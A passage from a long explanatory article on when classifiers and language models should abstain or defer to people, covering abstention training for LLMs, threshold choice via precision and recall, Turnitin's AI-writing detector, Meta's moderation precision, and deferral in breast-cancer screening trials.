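They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, PopQA and TriviaQA. TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy applied to the same models before any training. All of TruthRL's advantage came from answering ability, which averaged 5.1 points.

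An outside threshold on a model trained to answer better should therefore do about as well. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with a binary reward for right answers, then used a probe of its activations as the confidence score. The table gives the selective risk in each case, at the coverage that TruthRL reached with an abstention reward of 0:

| Model | Questions | Coverage | TruthRL | Probe threshold, no accuracy training | Accuracy training, then probe threshold |
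|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NaturalQuestions | 51% | 40.5% | 47.1% | 38.6% |
| | PopQA | 20% | 29.1% | 34.3% | 29.0% |
| | TriviaQA | 73% | 16.2% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | NaturalQuestions | 50% | 37.3% | 41.3% | 33.3% |
| | PopQA | 20% | 31.5% | 29.9% | 25.0% |
| | TriviaQA | 78% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NaturalQuestions | 77% | 33.6% | 38.9% | 35.2% |
| | PopQA | 43% | 27.9% | 36.5% | 30.8% |
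| | TriviaQA | 90% | 10.8% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| Average | | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

Across all three abstention rewards, training for accuracy and then applying a threshold had a mean risk 1.5 points below TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. It also beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method, by 9.4. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from a 5-point lead on Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason at length before answering. TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other two. The two approaches therefore look about equal in accuracy, but a threshold applied after training lets an operator choose the coverage.

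Accuracy training damaged some confidence scores. For Llama, semantic entropy and the scores based on token probabilities were often much worse at ranking answers afterwards. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model, a step that requires answers marked right or wrong. They also trained and tested it on the same kind of question each time, which favours a probe.

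Zhang and colleagues point out that this finding matches what Feng and colleagues saw in image classifiers. In both cases, training with abstention improved the answers, but an ordinary confidence score was about as good as the learned abstention at deciding which answers to withhold.

### Results that favour learned abstention

Arora and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a training method designed to avoid collapse. Instead of an average reward, it maximises

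(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

where c is between 0 and 1 and sets how cautious the model should be. The slope of log p is 1/p, which cancels the factor that makes ordinary updates vanish when success becomes rare. Each training question also came with an instruction that matched its value of c, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". One model therefore learned five levels of caution, and a user can change its answer rate by changing the instruction.

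On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of a 4-billion-parameter model cut wrong answers from 79.1% of all problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points. On the mathematics tests overall, the method gave more right answers than RLCR with a threshold when both gave wrong answers at the same rate.

However, RLCR's stated confidence is not the strongest baseline, since Damani and colleagues' separate judge ranked mathematics answers much better. Arora and colleagues' method may also have taught the model to solve more problems. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they didn't separate that effect from improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. A comparison with an accuracy-trained model that uses a good probe would be more informative.

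Learned abstention has a clearer advantage in tasks with many steps, where a threshold on the final answer comes too late. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle game that ends when the player reveals a mine. Their method treated surviving without finishing the puzzle as a safe fallback. With c = 0.5, the model solved 77% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 6%, compared with 67% and 17% for a model rewarded only for solving them. The model without a fallback took more fatal risks towards the end of the game, when a cautious move could no longer earn a reward.

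A third option is to train a judge of the answers instead of the model that gives them. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), training a set of small add-on weights to judge whether the original model's answers were right. They compared the judge with a calibrated P(True) score from the untrained model, at break-even confidences of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the trained judge raised average coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among the answers given from 23% to 14.5%. Four versions of reinforcement learning with an error penalty all scored lower than the judge, and the differences between them varied too much from run to run to show which changes helped. Three runs of the judge took under two hours of computing time, compared with nearly 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

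The improvement only partly carried over to NaturalQuestions, which Terven and colleagues used for testing but not for training. The judge still beat P(True) there on average, but 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a program that always abstains. Some of the answers marked wrong were right but worded unexpectedly. Correcting the cases that a person reviewed brought the score closer to zero but didn't show that the judge was better than always abstaining.

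### Questions that have no answer

Most of these experiments use questions that have a known answer, though the model may not know it. AbstentionBench (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers more reasons to abstain, including missing information, false premises and answers that nobody knows. Damani and colleagues summarise its results as showing that language models often fail to abstain in these cases, and that training them to reason frequently makes this worse. Rewarding right answers does not train a model to recognise questions that have no answer.

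Arora and colleagues' newer results suggest that training can reverse this even without unanswerable questions. They tested their 4-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics problems, on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history, medicine and geography. The benchmark's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and on few of the others. The model scored 0.47 with a fairly bold instruction and 0.68 with the most cautious one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general-purpose model of the same size from 2025, scored 0.59. Part of the gain may come from the instruction to avoid guessing, and the test covers only small models.

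## Choosing thresholds from precision and recall

The F1 score in AbstentionBench combines two measures, precision and recall, which engineers also use to set thresholds for detectors. A detector is a classifier that looks for one kind of item, such as spam or tumours, and flags any item that scores above a threshold. The items it should flag are called positives.

Suppose an online marketplace receives 100,000 listings a day, of which 1,000 are scams. Its operator is considering two thresholds for its scam detector:

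| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Scams missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest listings flagged (false alarms) | 1,980 | 99 |
| Honest listings not flagged | 97,020 | 98,901 |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive. It is 900 out of 2,880 at the loose threshold and 600 out of 699 at the strict one. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, the share of honest listings flagged, which is 2% at the loose threshold and 0.1% at the strict one.

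Accuracy is a poor guide when positives are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these listings, while the loose threshold is right about 98%. Turnitin (2024), which makes a detector for AI-written essays, uses a similar example to explain why it doesn't report accuracy.

### Two thresholds and a review band

The operator can use both thresholds. The marketplace removes listings that score above the strict one, leaves up those below the loose one, and sends the rest to moderators:

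| Decision | Listings | Scams | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 699 | 600 | 99 |
| Send to a moderator | 2,181 | 300 | 1,881 |
| Leave up | 97,120 | 100 | 97,020 |

The detector abstains on listings in the middle band. Its coverage is 97.8%, and it makes 199 errors in 97,819 decisions, a selective risk of 0.2%. With the strict threshold alone it would make 499 errors, and with the loose one alone 2,080. Moderators make mistakes too, so the whole system would make more than 199 errors.

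Only 14% of the listings in the band are scams, so a detector that had to give the more likely answer would leave most of these listings up. They go to a moderator because a missed scam does more harm than a few minutes of checking. The abstention zone for tumour scans runs from 2% to 80% for the same kind of reason.

Facebook and Instagram have a similar arrangement. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers.

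### Five ways to choose

An operator may promise sellers a minimum precision and use the lowest threshold that meets it. This caps selective risk for removals only and, as with any such cap, using it means assuming that only the average matters. If a medium threshold flags 700 scams and 250 honest listings, its precision is 74%, and an operator who requires 70% would accept it. But the medium threshold removes 251 more listings than the strict one, and 151 of those are honest.

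An average over different kinds of content has the same weakness. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that each quarter Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals were 95% correct and 10 million incitement removals only 70% correct, overall precision would still be 94%. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each kind of harm when it estimates the number of mistakes.

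A minimum recall suits cases where a miss is very serious, such as screening for a dangerous disease. The operator picks the highest threshold that still catches, say, 90% of positives. This assumes that staff can handle all the resulting false alarms and that somebody can count the misses. Counting misses is hard because reviewers normally see only what the detector sends them. In the marketplace, 100 scams are among the 97,120 listings left up, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

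Reviewing the whole band takes 2,181 checks to find 300 scams, or 7.3 checks per scam. If moderators are always right, reviewing the band is therefore better than using the strict threshold alone whenever missing a scam is worse than doing 7.3 checks. But the 251 listings between the strict and medium thresholds contain 100 scams, or one for every 2.5 checks, while the other 1,930 take nearly ten checks per scam. An operator who considers a missed scam as bad as eight checks should review the first group and leave the second up.

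Review capacity can also determine the thresholds. An operator with time for about 250 checks a day would choose the same narrow band without assigning any prices. This assumes that work arrives steadily. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) drops this assumption and models a platform where arrivals and staffing vary and posts wait in a queue. Its algorithm weighs the harm from posts that nobody reviews against the harm from delay. It also accounts for the fact that the human decisions it learns from cover only the posts it sent for review.

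The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and many engineers choose the threshold that maximises it. In counts,

F1 = 2 × positives flagged / (all items flagged + all positives)

The loose threshold scores 0.46, the medium one 0.72 and the strict one 0.71, so F1 favours the medium one. Choosing by F1 builds in a judgement about how to weigh missed scams against false alarms. Flagging one more listing, with probability p of being a scam, adds 2p to the top of the F1 fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1.

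If this detector's best possible F1 is 0.72, maximising F1 means flagging every listing with more than a 36% chance of being a scam. That cut-off is right only if a missed scam is about 1.8 times (0.64/0.36) as bad as a false alarm. For a weaker detector whose best F1 is 0.40, the cut-off would be 20%, and a missed scam would count as four false alarms. The weight placed on a missed scam therefore depends on how good the detector is, although victims lose the same amount either way.

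F1 also excludes the honest listings that the detector correctly left alone. If the operator treated "honest" as the positive class instead, the medium threshold's F1 would rise from 0.72 to 0.997 with no change in the detector's decisions. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) calls this asymmetry a problem when both kinds of error are serious, and notes that researchers have used F1 to evaluate tumour classification. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers the F-measure unsuitable for most purposes. Its general form lets the user weight precision and recall differently, but most people leave the weights equal. Hand (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, describes the H-measure, an alternative that measures how much a classifier reduces the expected loss from errors compared with a random one.

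### Which data to use

Engineers usually split their labelled items into three sets. They train the detector on the first, choose the threshold on the second (often called the validation set), and measure final performance on the third. The training items are unsuitable for choosing the threshold because the detector has adapted to them and separates them better than it will separate new ones.

The third set is needed because the threshold that does best on the validation set may do so partly by luck, as with the bank's digit reader. In a validation set of 10,000 listings, the strict threshold would flag only about 70, and chance would often shift the measured precision by four points in either direction. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the final test results, the test set has become a second validation set, and someone needs to label a new test set.

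### When positives become rarer

The share of items that are positive is their prevalence. Suppose the number of scams drops from 1,000 a day to 100 and nothing else changes. The strict threshold still catches 60% of the scams, which is now 60, and still flags 0.1% of the honest listings, which is about 100. Its precision falls from 86% to about 38%. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

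precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

An operator who keeps removing everything above the strict threshold now removes more honest listings than scams. The loose threshold's precision falls to 4%, and moderators have to check 64 listings in the band for each scam they find, up from about 7.

The formula also shows why a detector's precision can be higher in a test than in use. If a vendor tested the strict threshold on equal numbers of scams and honest listings, its precision would be 99.8%. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better from such a test because neither depends on the proportion of scams. A buyer can combine them with an estimate of prevalence among its own listings to estimate precision in use.

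### Drift

Scammers also change their methods, which is hard to distinguish from a fall in the number of scams. Suppose new wording halves the strict threshold's recall, so it catches 300 of 1,000 scams and still flags 99 honest listings. Precision drops to 75%. If recall had stayed at 60% and the number of scams had halved, the threshold would also have caught 300 scams and flagged about 99 honest listings. The removed listings look the same in both cases, but the marketplace misses 700 scams in the first and 200 in the second. To find out which has happened, the operator has to label some of the listings the detector would normally leave up.

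Turnitin's essay detector shows how large the effect can be. Its first version mainly recognised the style of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It caught 90% of the documents in the company's standard test but only 40% of those written by the newer GPT-4, a gap that a test on human essays alone could not have revealed. Turnitin trained the second version partly on AI text that another program had paraphrased, and it caught 77% of the GPT-4 documents.

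Re-tuning means choosing the thresholds again on recent labelled items, often after retraining the detector. It makes old and new scores hard to compare. For example, the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before an October 2025 update could get a different AI score from a final version submitted after it.

### Turnitin hides its low scores

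Turnitin added an AI-writing detector to its widely used plagiarism software in April 2023. The detector scores overlapping passages of a few hundred words, then gives each sentence the average score of the passages that contain it. A sentence counts as AI-written if its average is above a threshold, and a document counts as AI-generated if more than 20% of its sentences do. Teachers see this percentage, which measures how much of the document was flagged. Low percentages turned out to be less reliable, so Turnitin came to treat the percentage as a confidence score too.

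In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, explains that the company keeps its false-positive rate below 1% because it would rather miss some AI writing than accuse honest students. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported a test on 800,000 student papers written before ChatGPT came out. False alarms were more common when the score was below 20%, and the company put an asterisk next to such scores. It considered hiding them, but teachers objected that this would take away information they could judge for themselves.

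On 16 July 2024, Turnitin stopped showing AI writing scores between 1% and 19%, according to the release notes in its *AI writing detection model*. For scores in that range, reports now show only an asterisk and highlight no text. Turnitin's help page on the asterisk still describes the same rule.

This is only partial abstention, because a suspicious teacher who sees an asterisk instead of 0% still learns that the detector found something. The rule also treats a false alarm the same as a correct detection of one AI-written paragraph in a long essay.

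In the 2024 tests, the detector flagged 0.51% of 719,877 papers from before 2019. Its recall was 91% on 2,970 documents with some or all of their text written by AI, and 78% on AI text that had gone through a paraphrasing program. These figures don't tell a teacher how likely it is that a flagged student is innocent, because that depends on how many students use AI. For 10,000 papers, the 0.51% and 91% figures imply:

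| Share of papers with AI writing | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,559 | 26 | 99% |
| 10% | 912 | 46 | 95% |
| 1% | 91 | 50 | 64% |

In a class where hardly anyone uses AI, more than a third of the flags would fall on honest students.

Early use was probably nearer the middle row. By mid-May 2023 the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and flagged 9.6% of them as containing more than 20% AI writing. The first version's measured false-positive rate was 0.7%, so at most about 7% of those flags, or 270,000 papers, would have been false.

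Turnitin's two error rates for sentences are not directly comparable. In 2023 it reported a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, explains as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, or 1 minus precision. The 2024 paper reports 0.42% for the same version of the detector, but this is the share of human-written sentences that it highlights. The two rates have different denominators and come from different sets of documents, so the lower one doesn't show a tenfold improvement.

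Many universities have since switched the detector off. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) announced Washington State University's decision and named six other large American universities that had banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports the figures from Davis's memo. The detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. A false-positive rate of 1% would mean almost 1,500 false flags, and the 0.51% that Turnitin measured would mean about 760 at most. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

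It is also disputed whether the errors affect all groups of students equally. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British think tank HEPI, argues that universities are using systems that treat international students as the group most likely to cheat. In Turnitin's own test on about 9,000 human-written documents, the false-positive rate was 0.86% for people learning English and 0.87% for native speakers. This is evidence against a gap between the two groups in those documents, though both rates are well above 0.51%.

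Hiding low scores can't help a student whose score is high but wrong. A professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student's essay a zero after the detector scored it as 100% AI-generated, according to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* (2026). The student sued, and a judge reversed the punishment and ordered the university to expunge the record, as CBS News reported in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Mount Royal University argues in its *Advisory* that a detector score can't meet the standard of proof in misconduct cases, and notes that Turnitin tells universities not to rely on the score alone.

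Turnitin has kept the 20% rule and updated its detector in October 2025 and February 2026 to catch more AI writing. It describes both updates as "maintaining a low false positive rate", but the release notes include no new figures.

### Meta demands more confidence before removing posts

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a similar shift towards precision on 7 January 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the shift to mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day. Leaving aside large spam attacks, it estimated that one or two in every ten may have been mistakes, which would mean a precision of 80% to 90%.

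Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on users reporting a post before it took action. The table shows the figures Meta has reported since. The last column gives the share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content, a measure of what the company failed to remove in time.

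| Period | Wrongful removals | Violent content, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Mid-2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | precision above 90% on Facebook, 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| End of 2025 | about the same, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Mid-2026 | precision about 91% and 92% | 0.20–0.21% |

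The claim that mistakes fell by half is hard to assess. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the figure, and that spam removals had dropped from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter. A company that removes half as much with the same precision makes half as many mistakes. The same caution applies to the 75% cut reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

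Precision is better evidence, and Meta first published it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Reviewers estimate it by re-examining a sample of removed items, and a third person settles any disagreement between two reviewers (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). The global results were at or near the top of the 80% to 90% range estimated for 2024. If precision was 85% in 2024, a rise to 90% would reduce mistakes per removal by a third. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal, but it suggests that much of the fall in US mistakes came from removing less.

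The same report states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This rate is far lower than one removal in ten because the denominator includes hundreds of billions of items, most of which were never likely to be removed. For every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals.

Violent content's share of views is now about three times what it was at the end of 2024, though the higher thresholds explain only part of the increase. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes, and the rise in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) links the latest rise to real-world events. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments to automatic detection, so the company's settings do affect how much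 violent content people see.

Critics expected a worse outcome. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes "hastily". It asked Meta to check whether less automatic detection would do more harm in countries with armed conflicts or other crises, since a global average would not show that harm. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and hoped the lighter restrictions would extend beyond contested topics in American politics.

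Meta has also automated the other edge of the review band, where language models now take some posts out of the review queue when they are highly confident that a post breaks no rule. Meta (2024) lists three factors that decide which of the remaining posts reviewers see first: how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better detector can reduce both. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, newer AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company plans to let such systems make the first decision only where they consistently do better than its existing systems, and to have people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

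## Passing hard cases to a person

In deferral, a classifier abstains and passes the case to a person or another system. For example, a marketplace might send doubtful listings to a moderator. The marketplace benefits only if the moderator judges those listings better than the classifier would have.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 95% of the 800 easy ones and 70% of the 200 hard ones right, for a total of 760 + 140 = 900. If its operator instead passes the hard cases to people who get 65% of them right, the total drops to 760 + 130 = 890. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, even though the model's selective risk halves from 10% to 5%.

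Low confidence alone is not enough reason for a model to defer to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should answer in those cases, even though its confidence is low. The decision to defer should depend on the doctor's accuracy on the cases that are hard for the model, because someone who is right on 97% of ordinary cases may be right on only 65% of those.

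### The rule for deferring

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right and h the probability that the person would be right on the same case. Let c be the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, and deferring has an expected loss of (1 − h) + c. Deferring is better when

h − c > p

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version without c, the cost of asking, and note that this cost is easy to add. If some errors do more harm than others, the operator compares expected losses instead of probabilities. The cost c includes any harm from delay, which is small for a routine scan but can be decisive when a driver has only seconds to respond.

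With c = 0.05, four cases come out as follows:

| Case | Model right (p) | Person right (h) | h − c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | model answers |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | defer |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | model answers |
| D | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | defer |

No threshold on the model's confidence can produce these choices, because the model should answer C at 55% confidence but defer D at 90%. It should also treat A and B differently, even though its confidence is the same for both.

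Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every input. The cost of abstaining is then d = (1 − h) + c. The bank's d of 0.2 assumed that the clerk always reads the digit correctly. If the clerk misread one digit in ten, d would be 0.3, and the machine should answer whenever it is at least 70% sure instead of 80%.

### Learning from the person's past decisions

Nobody knows h for a new case, so the system has to estimate it. Learning to defer does this with training examples that contain the input, the right label and a person's decision on that input. Ordinary training needs only the first two.

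Madras and colleagues train a model and a deferral rule together. For each example, the system incurs the model's loss if it answers and the person's loss if it defers, so training favours deferral where the person has done better. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" as one more category in the softmax. Their loss for an example is

−log(share for the right label) − [person was right] × log(share for "defer")

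The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Every example trains the model to raise the share for the right label, and examples that the person got right also raise the share for "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, the share for each label approaches its true probability divided by 1 + h, and the share for "defer" approaches h/(1 + h). The option with the largest share is then the right choice. In case A, the model's top label gets 0.70/1.65 = 42% and "defer" gets 39%, so the model answers. In case B, they get 37% and 47%, so it defers.

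When a small model or dataset can't cover every case, training the classifier together with the rule for handing over lets the model concentrate on the cases that people get wrong. Training the classifier first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the person's also works in principle, but it doesn't focus the model in this way. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two approaches on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the model and expert together reached 70.1% accuracy after joint training, compared with 62.3% when two networks were trained separately.

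Collecting a person's decision on every training example is expensive. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had people's labels for only 5,000 images. They used these to train a model that predicts when a person will err, then used its predictions in place of the missing labels for 50,000 more. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for the average human annotator alone. It passed 48% of the images to the annotator. The two-network method passed only 21%, but it was right on 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

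Methods that perform equally well can defer very different shares of cases. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to a learning-to-defer method. In diagnosing fluid around the lung, this cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with the same F1 score of 0.96.

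### When the person changes

Most of these experiments use a simulated person. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. Their simulated decision-maker was a second network that also received data on whether each defendant later reoffended violently, which partly reveals the answer. To imitate an inconsistent judge, they flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to defer more often on older defendants and less often on younger ones. Although the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone.

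That result depends on the decision-maker's weaknesses staying the same. Suppose a new reviewer is right on 65% of cases like B, where the previous one was right on 90%. The system still defers them, and its accuracy on these cases drops to 65%, below the 70% it would have reached by answering. The model's confidence can't be used to detect the drop, because neither the inputs nor the model has changed. New software, a different mix of cases or fatigue could have the same effect. *Predict Responsibly* suggests training on decisions from many people, since people tend to share weaknesses, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary over time.

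Deferral can also widen gaps in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive. The rate for African-American English was higher by 23 percentage points with the classifier alone and 3 with a simulated reviewer alone, but by 45 when the two were combined by comparing their confidence. An operator therefore has to test the combination, even if each part looks acceptable alone.

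### CoDoC: deferral tested on old records

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, adds deferral to a diagnostic model that the hospital can't retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022 preprint; final version 2023). CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past patients. It uses these to estimate, at each score, whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, and defers in the score ranges that favor the clinician. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual patients can't determine those ranges.

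The main test used breast scans from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC let the model decide most cases and sent the rest through this normal process. It found slightly more of the cancers than the normal process alone (68.3% against 67.6%) and reduced readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but their results table shows specificity rising from 96.1% to 96.9%, which implies a reduction nearer 20%.

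The tuberculosis results help explain when deferral works. Using chest X-rays from Bangladesh, the researchers combined radiologists with each of five commercial models. CoDoC improved on three of the models but not on the two strongest. For those two, the researchers fitted the deferral rule to the test data and allowed up to ten separate ranges for deferral. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the model alone. The radiologists did not outperform these two models by enough at any confidence level to make deferral worthwhile.

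In the English data, CoDoC also improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose opinions it had not been trained on. But the study was retrospective. The readers had made their decisions years earlier during ordinary screening, and none of them was reading a set of scans selected as difficult for a machine. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

### MASAI and PRAIM: screening real patients

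MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, a risk score in the AI group determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and the software also marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and that the AI group required 44% less reading work.

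Finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if more also appeared between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it didn't show a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

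The trial is strong evidence for a screening system that combines AI and radiologists, but only indirect evidence for deferral, because the AI never cleared a woman on its own. At least one radiologist read every scan, and the AI determined which scans got a second reading. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from sending the right scans to two readers and how much from the marks on the images. It covered one country and one AI system, and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

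PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, comes closer to true deferral (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 57% of scans as normal and warned radiologists when they had cleared a scan it rated highly suspicious. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences that the adjustment missed could remain.

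The German radiologists also read every scan, including the tagged ones. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been called back for more tests. Of about 155,000 tagged scans in the AI group, 20 led to a cancer diagnosis because a radiologist disagreed with the tag. Full automation would have missed those 20 cancers, as well as any that the radiologists also missed.

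### What the reviewer is told

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested whether people judge deferred cases differently when they know a machine has deferred them. They showed 198 people 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether an animal was present. A model had deferred all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each kind of message. The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages.

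| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. People tended to find the same images hard as the model did, so they were least able to reject its guess when it was wrong. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1.

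If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help once the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred images (8.7/13.8). The researchers chose the 50% in this experiment, so hiding the prediction is not a general rule. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or for experts. Still, a deferral rule trained on decisions that people made without a message may have the wrong value of h, so the operator should measure people's accuracy with the messages they will see.

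### Over-reliance on the answers the system gives

Many organisations ask people to check the model's answers as well as decide the cases it defers. Those checks catch few errors if people simply agree with the model. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 scans, far more often than a real product's would be. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice.

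A missing warning can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Training may not be enough to protect people. Wrong suggestions from a language model made 44 doctors' reasoning less accurate even though they had completed a 20-hour course on AI. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

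The German data allow a rough check for over-reliance in real screening, because the software also tagged scans in the control group without showing anyone the tags. Among scans tagged "normal", radiologists found cancer in 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, but in only 0.13 per 1,000 where at least one reader could use the software. This could mean that the tag made them less alert. But they sent about 5% of these scans to a group discussion in both cases, which suggests that they were still willing to disagree with it. The rates are based on only 25 and 20 cancers, too few to show which explanation is right. In MASAI, sensitivity rose overall, so any harm from over-reliance was smaller than the benefit.

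### Overloaded reviewers

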